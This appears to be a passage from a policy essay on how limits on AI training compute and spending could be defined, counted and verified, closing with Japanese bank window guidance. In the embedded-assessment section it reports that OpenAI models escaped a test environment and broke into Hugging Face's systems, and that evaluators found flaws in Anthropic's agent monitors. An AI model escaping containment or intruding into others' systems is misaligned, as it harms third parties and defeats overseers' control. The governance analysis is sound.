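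Three researchers have objected that these exclusions, along with some of the Forum's other guidelines, would let developers leave large parts of their work out of the count. They propose seven principles for counting both compute and cost:

1. Count the whole of development, including more than the final training run.
2. Leave out the cost and compute behind open resources that already existed, such as a public dataset or a model that anyone can download.
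3. Leave out work that reduces risk, so that a developer does not use up its allowance by making a model safer.
4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require reports that list each item separately.
6. Set independent thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting standards regularly.

The Forum has a good case for excluding recomputation. Repeating all the intermediate calculations adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the formula's 6 becomes 8. In the example, this would raise the pre-training run from 6 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP. With reinforcement learning, the total would rise from 9 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 and exceed the limit, although the company would have the same model. A regulator might still prefer to include recomputation, because it uses electricity too, and an outsider relying on electricity records can't distinguish it from new work.

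The case for excluding abandoned runs is weaker. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP on each, then keeps the best and deletes the rest. The Forum's rule would count only 2 × 10^25, though the developer needed 10^26 to find out which version was best. Erben and colleagues still side with the Forum, because they see experiments as contributing to the field's general progress rather than to one model. Their reasoning suits a rule meant to identify powerful models. A government that wants to slow a company down has more reason to count experiments, because the company learns from them how to build its next model.

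These exclusions could remove most of a developer's research compute from the count. In Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu draw on documents from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They explain that before the final run, companies use compute to test ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release.

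Excluding safety work, as the third principle requires, would create a loophole because, as Erben and colleagues warn, training techniques meant for safety can also make models more capable. A narrower exclusion might cover only tests that leave the model unchanged. The second principle's drawback is that it favours companies that start from somebody else's model. A developer that built on Llama 3.1 could leave out 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that a rival training from scratch would have to count.

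### Text and games that models generate

When the European Union drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, so a developer could ignore the other stages without changing the total much. Epoch AI points out that generating synthetic data and training for reasoning can now use significant compute, but rules often leave them out. For example, Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training.

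One study suggests a two-part test for deciding which compute to count. Compute counts if it directly changes the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The second part matters for programs like AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and 10^11 FLOP to learn from it, so counting only the changes to the parameters would miss more than 99% of the compute. Under the test, the searches count because they produced games that depended on the program's state at the time.

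By the same test, text that one model writes for another usually doesn't count, because a developer could reuse it to train many models. Auditors would also struggle to tell which parts of a dataset came from a model. The company in the example would therefore leave 4 × 10^25 FLOP out of its total. It could exploit this rule by shifting as much work as possible into generating data. But if the rule counted the company's own synthetic data and not purchased data, the company could pay somebody else to generate the text.

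Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case, in which a powerful model discovers a more efficient design for AI systems and the developer uses it to train a new model with much less compute. They ask whether some of the first model's compute should count toward the new model's total, and how anyone could divide the credit if human researchers also contributed to the discovery.

### The counting rules in law

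The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages before the act's articles, says this total includes computation for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, but it does not mention abandoned training runs.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute "reasonably straightforward" for developers to estimate. The annex describes two methods, one based on hardware and the other on the model's architecture. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. A developer that counts differently therefore risks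 a dispute with the Commission but has not automatically broken the law.

SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. It doesn't expressly count compute used to generate synthetic data or spent on abandoned runs. The heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

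New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one, if the distillation used over $5 million of compute. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law and added a $500 million revenue threshold for developers.

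The table applies several counting rules to the company in the example, in units of 10^25 FLOP. The limit is 10.

| Counting rule | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Abandoned runs | Synthetic data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run only | 6 | – | – | – | 6 |
| Erben and colleagues | 6 | 3 | – | – | 9 |
| SB 53, reading its list narrowly | 6 | 3 | – | – | 9 |
| AI Act, following Recital 111 | 6 | 3 | Not mentioned | 4 | 13, or 15 with abandoned runs |
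| Everything | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 15 |

The company would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 under every rule in the table, but could argue that it stayed below California's. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that American states could answer such questions differently even if they adopt similar thresholds, so a model might fall under one state's rules but not another's.

None of these laws caps compute, and a counting rule that works for a threshold may be too loose for a cap. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. They consider the error tolerable because compute thresholds usually differ by factors of ten. But a developer under a cap has reason to plan to use every FLOP it is allowed. If it left out 20% of its true total and reported 10^26 FLOP, it would have used 1.25 × 10^26. Even the 5% error that the Forum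 allows would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half of the EU's threshold.

### Periods, companies and the starting figure

A compute limit can apply to each model or to everything a company trains in a year. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP per model, a developer could train five models with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each. A limit of 10^26 FLOP per calendar year would prevent this, but the developer could still use 10^26 FLOP in November and December and another 10^26 in January and February, which is twice the yearly limit in four months. A limit on any twelve consecutive months would prevent this too.

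Developers also keep changing models after release. Recital 111 covers work before deployment, so a developer might release a model early and continue training it without the later compute being counted. SB 53 avoids this by counting later modifications too. If developers build models that learn continuously from use, almost any activity could count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that including all the compute used to run such models would make the measure much less useful for telling capable models from weaker ones.

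A promise not to double compute also needs a starting figure counted by the same rules as the later one. Suppose that last year's 5 × 10^25 FLOP covered only the final pre-training run, and the company used 1.2 × 10^26 in all. This year's total of 1.5 × 10^26 would be three times the first figure but only 1.25 times the second, so whether the company appeared to have kept its promise would depend on which figure the chief executive quoted.

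The limit must also name the companies it covers. If it binds only the company that agreed to it, a sister company could do the reinforcement learning. SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliates, but a compute limit would need to combine their training as well. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking.

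Independent companies that work together are harder to classify. According to the law firm Freshfields, when several organisations develop a model together, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, which has legal duties under the act, but sometimes the provider is the group itself. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

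If a cap of 10^26 FLOP borrowed this rule, one company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and pass it to a partner, which could add 2.9 × 10^25 without becoming responsible for the model. The finished model would have taken 1.19 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither company would have exceeded the cap. An annual cap on each company would have the same weakness even without the one-third rule. Regulators could instead count all the compute used for the finished model, whoever supplied it, but the partner would then need reliable figures from the original developer.

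### What a computer cluster costs

Money may seem easier to count, since every company keeps accounts. But accounts can show very different spending on the same computers. Suppose a developer wants the use of 100,000 chips for five years. It could buy them for $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total. If it spreads this cost evenly over five years, as accountants do when they depreciate equipment, the chips cost $0.6 billion a year. If it rents them at $2 an hour, it pays

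100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $1.75 billion a year.

| What the limit counts | First year | Each of the next four years | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases when the company pays | $3 billion | $0 | $3 billion |
| Depreciation | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion | $3 billion |
| Rent | $1.75 billion | $1.75 billion | $8.8 billion |

The buyer would break a spending limit of $1 billion a year once if the limit counted purchases, and never if it counted depreciation. The renter would break it every year, even though each would get the same compute, about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year at 40% utilisation. A limit that counts depreciation and rent would therefore push developers to own their chips, which favours companies that can raise $3 billion at once.

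The comparison also leaves out some costs of buying, because rent usually covers the building, network and electricity, while the purchase price covers only the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion implies that 100,000 H100s need a site of about 100 megawatts. Electricity to run that site at full power would cost about $61 million a year at seven cents per kilowatt-hour, which explains little of the gap.

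Depreciation also depends on judgment. If the developer assumes that its chips will last six years instead of five, the annual cost falls to $0.5 billion, even though its computing hasn't changed. The written limit would therefore have to specify the chip lifespan used to count spending, whatever the company assumes in its own accounts.

An annual spending limit has to specify whether a long contract counts when it is signed or when payment is due. Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion would break almost any annual limit if they counted at signing. If commitments counted only when payment was due, a developer could promise restraint this year while committing itself to enormous growth the next.

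### Spending that does not look like spending

A developer can also get compute without paying the market price in cash. Cloud companies sometimes invest in AI developers and provide part of the investment as computing credits. If a developer receives $1 billion of credits in exchange for shares, a limit on cash payments would not cover any of the computing bought with those credits.

Related companies can set almost any price between themselves. If the developer's parent owns the 100,000 chips and charges $1 per chip-hour instead of $2, the developer's reported spending falls from $1.75 billion to $0.88 billion, which is within the limit. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have avoided this problem by valuing training compute at average market prices for cloud computing when training began, regardless of what the developer actually paid. The same rule would cover credits and make buyers and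 renters comparable. But it requires a count of the chips and hours, so a spending limit with this rule would need most of the information that a compute limit needs.

Spending through a joint venture can be missed or counted twice. If two developers each own half of a $3 billion cluster, a limit could count $1.5 billion against each of them, or the full $3 billion against whichever company controls the venture. If neither company controls it, each may report only its share of the venture's profit or loss, and the purchase may not appear in either company's spending. Counting the cost of the chips each developer uses would be fairer, particularly if one of them does most of the training.

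Staff pay can be as important as hardware. A thousand researchers who each cost $1 million a year would add $1 billion to a developer's spending, so a limit that included pay could force it to choose between researchers and chips. If pay is exempt, a developer that buys fewer chips can use the savings to hire people who make training more efficient. Drafters must also decide how to value pay in shares, which can be worth much more when an employee receives them than when the company promised them. Formula One excludes drivers' salaries from its cost cap and has a separate formula for teams' aerodynamic computing.

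### Why a fixed dollar limit loosens

Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chips' performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. At that rate, a fixed budget buys 1.3 times as much computing after one year, 2.2 times after three and 3.7 times after five. To hold the amount of computing steady, a government would have to cut the dollar limit by about 23% every year. But a shortage that doubled rents would halve the amount of computing a developer could rent under the same limit.

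Better algorithms loosen limits on both money and compute. If they still have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months, then after three years a fixed FLOP limit would allow 16 times as much effective training as at the start, and a fixed dollar limit would allow about 35 times as much because chips would also be cheaper.

A limit can change on a schedule. According to Transformer, the leaked draft of what became the AI Diffusion Rule capped approved data centres in many countries at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion (about 320,000 H100s) in early 2027. The officials who drafted it wanted these data centres to stay about a year behind the largest ones they expected companies to build. Developers could plan around such a schedule, but it would become too strict or too loose if the officials' forecast was wrong.

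### Research spending as a trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample spending trigger covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that lawmakers can track a handful of large companies more easily than changes in training methods, and that a high threshold would spare start-ups. They also compare AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and whose safety depends on how the whole firm operates.

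This approach would avoid several of the disputes about training compute. All four kinds of work in the example are research and development, so nobody would have to decide whether abandoned runs or synthetic data belong to a particular model. The approach would also cover a company that spends heavily on research but keeps each model below a compute threshold.

The main weakness Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge is that dangerous capabilities could spread to companies that spend much less. Their trigger would then still cover frontier developers but miss some of the companies that could cause harm.

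Accounting disputes would also matter less under a spending trigger than under a spending cap. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity alone in 2025. Its research spending would probably exceed $1 billion under almost any reasonable accounting method, so a dispute over depreciation would seldom change whether the rules applied. If $1 billion were a cap, each accounting choice could decide whether the company had to stop a project. The company would also have to fit safety research under the same cap as everything else, unless the rules exempted it and somebody checked that spending labeled as safety research really was.

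### What a written limit has to say

The telephone promise contains a number, a rough period and the phrase "training compute". The official would need to add most of the terms below before anyone could judge compliance. The sample wording is illustrative.

| Clause | Sample wording for a limit on training compute |
|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | No more than 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point, each counted once at any precision |
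| Work included | Pre-training, all later training, abandoned runs, and synthetic data that the company generates or buys |
| Work excluded | Recomputation, and tests that do not change a model |
| Outside resources | Training compute counts for models that the company obtains from a partner, but not for models that were already free to download on the date of signing |
| Method | Chips × peak rate × measured utilisation × time, with an estimate from parameters and tokens as a cross-check. The higher figure decides |
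| Period | Any twelve consecutive months |
| Companies and hardware | The developer and every company under common control, using chips they own, rent or borrow, plus work that others do for them |
| Starting figure, if the limit is relative | Last year's total under these same rules, with the calculation attached |
| Prices, if the limit covers money | Market rent for every chip-hour, including credits and chips the company owns, with a separate rule for staff pay |
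| Notice | A forecast four weeks before any large run, and a final figure within two weeks of its end |
| Records | Chip numbers and types, hours, utilisation, model size and token counts for each stage of training |
| Changes and disputes | A review every six months, and a named person who decides how to count a new technique |

The clause on notice would let the official object before a run begins. The AI Act already requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass its threshold. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know this before pre-training begins, because they have to reserve so much computing in advance. They recommend a first notice three to four weeks before training and further reports after it.

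Two people could discuss all these clauses by phone, but six months later they probably wouldn't remember them all the same way. If the official has no time to draft anything, she would do better to ask for a cruder limit, such as no training job on more than 20,000 chips before March. The company could still run several smaller jobs or run one for longer, but both of them would probably remember the number and the date, and neither would need last year's total or a definition of synthetic data.

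## Checking the count, with and without publication

Suppose the official gets her limit in writing, at 10^26 operations in any twelve months, and at the end of the year the developer reports using 9 × 10^25. The developer may have understated the size of the training run it described, or left out another run. Studying the report closely might reveal an understated run but would not reveal a missing one.

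*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scheme that covers both problems. (This Baker works at RAND, a research institute, and is not the economist who studied relational contracts.) The scheme adapts the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries' nuclear declarations are both correct and complete. A developer first declares which chips it owns and what it used them for. The verifier then makes four checks.

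| Task | Check | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Declared compute was used as declared | The declaration is accurate | The run really took 9 × 10^25 operations |
| | The declared work obeys the rule | The total is under 10^26, counted by the agreed method |
| No large undeclared compute exists | Known data centres did no other large jobs | The same chips did not train a second model in the summer |
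| | There are no unknown clusters | The company has no chips that it left out of its declaration |

A developer that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If three checks would each catch it 90% of the time and a fourth only 30% of the time, its risk of being caught is about 30%, and it will weigh that risk against the gain from a breach. Money spent improving the other three checks would be mostly wasted, unless the developer spreads its cheating thinly across all four.

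The scheme comes from a working paper that had not been peer reviewed and was written with hostile governments in mind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also assumes that the opponent is a determined state. It concludes that most of the methods it describes need years of research, but that physical access to data centres can often replace technology that isn't ready. An American company is easier to check than a hostile state, because it cannot turn inspectors away at a border and a court can order it to hand over documents.

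### Which limits are easiest to check

A cap on the number of chips a developer owns is the easiest to check. If the cap is 50,000 chips, a developer that declares 60,000 has admitted a breach, so a developer can hide a breach only by leaving chips out of its declaration. The use of the chips doesn't matter. As Baker and colleagues point out, the verifier therefore needs only the declaration and a search for undeclared clusters, which removes three of the four checks. If the cap also covers rented chips, as it should, the verifier also needs records from the companies that rent them out.

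Total spending can be checked by comparing the developer's records with those of the recipients it paid, which accountants have long experience doing. But the total depends on how the rule treats leases, credits and related companies. A verifier who distrusts the books also has nothing else to count, whereas she could count chips in person.

To check the compute in one training run, the verifier has to know what the chips did, which jobs belonged to the run and how efficiently they ran. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper proposing ways to track how far AI does AI research, notes that pre-training takes months of planning and dedicated hardware. A verifier looking for a pre-training run can therefore ignore thousands of smaller jobs.

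The share of compute that goes to each use is the hardest to check, because somebody has to label every chip-hour (one chip working for one hour). Measurements such as power draw may distinguish training from inference, but Baker and colleagues consider this distinction too coarse for most rules. Generating training data, for example, is also inference. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, developers probably already track their compute closely to control costs, and the main difficulty is sorting it into categories.

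A company can sort its computing work honestly and still get more than one answer. *Who Pays for the KV Cache?* (2026) examines how to divide the cost of AI hardware that several users share, and finds that reasonable methods disagree and none gives the true share. Suppose customers and a developer's own researchers use the same chips. Counting tokens might assign 73% of the work to customers, while counting processing time might assign them 66%. If a rule required at least 70% to go to customers, the company would comply only if it counted tokens. The paper recommends choosing a measure openly, listing idle chips separately and reconciling the totals with invoices every month.

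A regulator could avoid some of this sorting by restricting what certain chips can do. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of chips (128, for example) with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry the text of customers' questions and answers but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together. A verifier could count these chips as inference capacity without reading any code, although the chips could still generate training data.

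### Records of money, customers and chips

The most familiar method is a financial audit, in which auditors compare a developer's chip purchases, leases and electricity bills with bank payments and the suppliers' own records. Firms that do this work already exist. An audit might well reveal 30,000 undeclared chips, but it would not show what they computed, and it could miss computing capacity the developer obtained without a payment. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits only as a supplement because companies can forge documents, though forgery is riskier when employees can report it.

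Cloud providers normally charge for rented chips by the chip-hour, so they can tell from their records how much capacity each customer used without looking at the customer's model. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that auditors check these records. They rate the method as moderately effective and fairly intrusive. Nobody yet uses it to enforce export rules, but Avellar and Grunewald think it could be working within about a year. Cloud records leave out data centres that the developer owns, and they may name an intermediary instead of the real user.

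The regulator could use billing data to check the compute that serves customers. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys ways to govern AI models in use, reports that all four vendors it reviews already record the number of tokens in each request, and predicts that they could comply quickly if a regulator made such records compulsory. Although the records show that somebody received an answer, they do not show whether that customer was a friendly company generating training data for the developer. An auditor would also have to convert tokens into chip-hours.

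A chip registry lists who owns which chips and where they are, which is most of the information needed to check an ownership cap. US export rules already require some approved data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Even without a general registry, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. That gap would be serious in a treaty between rival states, but it matters less for a domestic cap on a few American developers, because the government could require chip sellers to report every chip they deliver to those developers.

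Inspectors can test a registry by visiting a data centre and comparing the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the list. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but costly, so they would save them for risky cases. Inspectors can still be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme in which inspectors were shown dummy servers with copied labels. Inspectors should therefore check that the machines work. The location of some chips can also be checked remotely. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply, and a slow reply suggests that the chip is further away than its owner claims. This method is cheap and unintrusive, but exporters don't yet use it to show compliance.

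A registry cannot show how the chips are used. A developer could keep exactly the number it declared and use all of them for a training run it did not disclose.

### Watching the chips at work

Satellite images and electricity records show where large data centres are and roughly how much power they use. Both sources exist today, and satellite imaging doesn't require the developer's permission. They work best on very large sites. Smaller ones look like ordinary commercial buildings, and concealment makes the search harder, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding hidden capacity the weakest part of verification. Epoch AI's public survey of data centres had located only 15% of the world's frontier chips, though it was limited to big facilities.

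Inside a known data centre, power meters can show how many chips are active and for how long. Baker and colleagues do not expect counting chip-hours to need much new research. Estimating the number of operations from the readings is harder, because a chip can run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of its peak rate, depending on the job. Its power use also depends on the type of arithmetic, the movement of data and the cooling.

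Re-running sampled work is the most direct way to test a declaration. The developer keeps its code, its data and snapshots of the model at different stages. The verifier picks a stretch of training at random, repeats it on a separate computer and checks whether the result approximately matches the next snapshot. A match is evidence that the declared work took place, but it does not reveal work the developer left out of the declaration. A dishonest developer might also prepare records of training that never happened, and researchers have not fully solved how to detect such records.

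This method also needs a computer that both sides trust. The developer has to be sure that the verifier cannot copy its model, and the verifier has to be sure that the developer has not tampered with the machine. But Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data for later checks would be cheap, on the order of 0.01% of the cost of processing the data with a large model.

In hardware attestation, a chip with the right security features signs a digital certificate recording which code, data and model it ran. In principle this gives the fullest view of any method, because the verifier doesn't have to infer from outside what the chip did. Nvidia and other designers already sell or plan chips with some of these features, but the features have a poor security record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies. Hardware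 flaws often can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

These weaknesses may matter less inside one country. The AI Futures Project thinks an AI company would struggle to defeat software-based attestation without physically tampering with its own data centres, and it considers such tampering unlikely. It expects auditors with broad access to be enough for domestic rules anyway.

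### People inside the developer

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works in the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. She could read the logs that assign jobs to chips, compare them with the finance team's figures and ask an engineer why 5,000 chips were missing from both. Someone working only from satellite images or invoices could not do this. She can still miss information that staff withhold, or a cluster that nobody in the office mentions.

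The method is new in AI, although inspectors have long worked this way at banks and nuclear plants. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the two assessments so far. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company didn't know about. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

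In the OpenAI visit, the evaluators' employee-like access did not let them question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Neither assessment was meant to measure compute. Embedded evaluators are available now, but they are untested for checking compliance with future pacing commitments, which Charnock and colleagues mention only as a possible extension.

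Their main recommendations would suit a compute limit well. Evaluators would work continuously and receive any information they asked for unless the company gave a specific reason for refusing. Continuous work matters for an annual cap because evaluators who visit for three weeks in March cannot rule out a training run in August. Anthropic's chief executive has committed to an ongoing arrangement, and OpenAI's has committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access.

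Whistleblowers need no new technology, but nobody knows how many violations they would reveal. Many people could report a large training run. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to its Gemini models. Each may know only one part of the work, so Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees the company's declarations in private. An engineer who remembers her cluster running throughout June could then recognise that a declaration listing it as idle that month was false.

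They also suggest that the company regularly send all relevant staff to a short meeting at the verifier's office. If everyone attends for the same length of time, managers can't tell who reported something. This protection would weaken if AI systems took over much of the engineering, because fewer people would know about any one run.

### A worked reconciliation

The verifier can combine this evidence by accounting for every chip's time. She adds up the available chip-hours, subtracts those with verified uses, and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. For example, a developer with 20,000 chips for a year has about 175 million chip-hours to account for.

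| Item | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Available: 20,000 chips × 8,760 hours | 175.2 |
| Serving customers, matched to usage records and bills | −96.0 |
| Declared training, matched to re-run samples | −62.5 |
| Idle or under repair, matched to power readings | −8.0 |
| Unexplained remainder | 8.7 |

A chip with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take

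10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours.

The remainder is only an eighth of that. If the rule forbids any single run above 10^26 FLOP, the verifier can be fairly confident that the developer did not hide one.

The verifier can be less confident if the rule limits the year's total. The declared training comes to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the unexplained hours could have added another 1.25 × 10^25, for a total of 1.025 × 10^26, slightly above the limit. The developer may be honest, but the verifier cannot confirm that it complied.

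The utilisation figure also needs checking. If the declared training really ran at 60% instead of 40%, it took only 41.7 million chip-hours, and the developer had another 20.8 million for other work. Baker and colleagues therefore describe a method in which the verifier assumes that the declared work ran efficiently. At 60%, the remainder rises to 29.5 million chip-hours, while a prohibited run needs only 46.3 million. The run still does not fit, but the margin is much narrower. Assuming high efficiency would make a developer with mediocre engineers appear to have many unexplained hours, so the verifier should assume a utilisation that companies can achieve in practice.

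The same percentage of unexplained time could hide more computing in a bigger fleet. In the first calculation, about 5% of the available hours were unexplained. For a developer with 500,000 chips, 5% is 219 million chip-hours, enough for three prohibited runs. The verifier would have to explain over 98% of this developer's chip-hours to rule out even one. A limit far below what a developer could compute is therefore hard to verify, even with careful records.

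It helps to know when and where the unexplained hours occurred. A few minutes between jobs on thousands of chips are less suspicious than a month on one large cluster. But Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at spreading training across many sites, so scattered hours do not rule out a violation.

If the numbers leave doubt, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate the particular site or team more closely. In an extreme case, she could demand that the developer switch off some of its clusters while she investigates. That would be very expensive for a commercial developer, so the agreement should specify who can order it and on what evidence.

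### What the regulator needs and what the public needs

For this reconciliation, the regulator needs the list of chips and their locations, rental contracts, job records, and enough about each model to estimate its compute. Much of this is commercially sensitive. A record of how the chips were used reveals more than a list of them, because it can contain the model and the methods behind it. Baker and colleagues propose running the tests on secured machines that report only whether the developer passed. For a domestic limit, it may be enough for an evaluator to read the records on site and take no copies.

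Confidential checks of this kind can establish whether a developer complied. A regulator that has a complete chip inventory learns nothing more about the developer by publishing it.

Publication lets others check the regulator. Suppose she accepts an unexplained remainder of 5% from one developer and punishes another for 3%. If both results are secret, only she can see the difference. If she publishes the terms, the counting method and each developer's remainder, the second developer can take the decision to court, and a legislative committee can ask for her reasons. A rival that is also holding back can see what standard of proof the others have met. She can publish all this without revealing model designs or the addresses of data centres.

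Charnock and colleagues propose a workable way to divide what is published from what stays private in embedded assessments. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and the evaluators would say whether the removed passages affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish its response. If serious concerns remained unresolved, the evaluators would take them to the company's board or a similar body, and eventually to the government. For a compute limit, the evaluators should probably tell the government sooner, because a quarter is long enough for a substantial training run.

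Under the AI Futures Project's allocation rule, publication replaces part of the checking. An auditor only has to confirm that the company published the work done on its safety share, not decide whether each experiment made models safer or more capable.

The group acknowledges that publication would lead to leaks and less relevant research. To limit these problems, the proposal would let companies withhold some kinds of code that the auditors approve in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask to withhold more in particular cases. But every exception would bring back some of the judgment that publication was meant to avoid, because auditors would have to check that the withheld part contained no advance in capabilities.

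The group accepts that some capabilities progress will still happen. When it models a 25% safety share, it assumes that the published work helps capabilities as much as an extra 5% of compute would. Publication also does not help verify the 70% of compute reserved for customers, so auditors still have to confirm that the customers are real and that the developer does not train on the results.

In the project's more confidential alternative, auditors check that the compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capabilities insights in its main models. This would protect trade secrets better, but it depends on the auditors' judgment, which outsiders could not test.

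### Checking a limit that nobody wrote down

If the limit is only spoken, the official can still gather facts from satellite images and chip sellers' records. If she and the chief executive agreed on a round number of chips, she can compare it with what she finds. She could also do most of the reconciliation if the company or a law gave her access to the company's records. But if the two of them disagree about what they prohibited, she would get stuck at the final step, comparing the remainder with the size of a prohibited run.

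Without a stated criterion for compliance, an auditor can report how much a developer used or spent, but not whether it complied. Even with full access to OpenAI's records, an auditor in 2024 could have said how many chip-hours the superalignment team had received, but not whether that was the promised 20%.

An embedded evaluator needs a contract that lets her examine compute, so someone has to tell her that the limit exists and include compute in the contract. Re-running sampled work and hardware attestation both test a company's declarations, but a company has little reason to file declarations under a limit it does not publicly acknowledge. Without declarations, staff who never saw the limit's terms would also have nothing to compare with their own memories.

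The official can fix much of this by sending the chief executive a short private note on the day of the call, stating the number, the unit and the period, and asking him to correct any errors within a week. An auditor could then use the note as the standard for checking the count.

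## Banks: spoken guidance, confidential agreements and public orders

Bank supervisors already have the kind of information that the official in the telephone example lacks. Banks report their loans, deposits and total assets every quarter on standard forms, and teams of examiners work all year at the largest American banks. Officials have tried to restrain banks by word of mouth, through published guidance, in confidential agreements and by public order. Since they could see much of each bank's books, the results depended more on the form of the limit and on what the bank stood to lose.

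### Window guidance in Japan

For about thirty years, the Bank of Japan told commercial banks how much they could increase their lending each quarter, a practice known as "window guidance" after the windows where banks dealt with borrowers. *From Window Guidance to Interbank Rates* (Angrick and Yoshino, 2018) describes regular meetings at which central bank officials gave each bank a quota. The officials relied on figures the banks supplied about their loans and borrowing. For example, if a bank had added ¥100 billion of loans in one quarter, a quota 30% lower would let it add up to ¥70 billion in the same quarter of the next year.

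Banks usually obeyed, although they had no legal duty to. *Japan's Monetary Policy Transition, 1955-2005* (Rhodes and Yoshino, 2007) explains why. The central bank lent to them at less than the market rate, so every bank wanted to borrow more than it could, and officials decided who received the loans. Banks also needed the Ministry of Finance's approval to open branches. A bank that ignored its quota risked a smaller one next time and worse terms on its dealings with the central bank. In terms of the compliance condition, the officials' goodwill was valuable, the banks needed it every quarter, and neither side expected the relationship to end.

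The quotas mattered most for the "city banks", the dozen or so large banks with branches across the country. In Rhodes and Yoshino's figures, which begin in 1964, these banks' lending stayed within one percent of the central bank's target in every quarter but one until 1970.

Trade magazines and the business newspaper *Nihon Keizai Shimbun* printed the informal quotas, which is how Angrick and Yoshino could compile them decades later. A bank could therefore find out what officials had asked of its rivals, which the chief executive in the telephone example cannot do.

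Close compliance is weaker evidence that guidance restrained lending in years when the Bank of Japan accepted the banks' own lending plans, because a bank could meet its own quota without giving up any loans. *Japanese Corporate Investment and Bank of Japan Guidance of Commercial Bank Lending* (Hoshi, Scharfstein and Singleton, 1993) reports that the central bank began to accept these plans in July 1977, returned to strict limits in 1979, and then accepted the plans in full from 1982 until 1989.

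### Whether the lending moved elsewhere

Even perfect compliance would achieve little if borrowers could get the same money elsewhere. The economist Akiyoshi Horiuchi argued in the 1970s that regional banks outside the guidance would replace everything the city banks cut. He reasoned that city banks that had to lend less would also borrow less from other banks, which would lower the interest rate between banks. Regional banks could then fund loans more cheaply and would lend more. Horiuchi studied lending from 1963 to 1975 and found no significant slowdown during periods of tight guidance.

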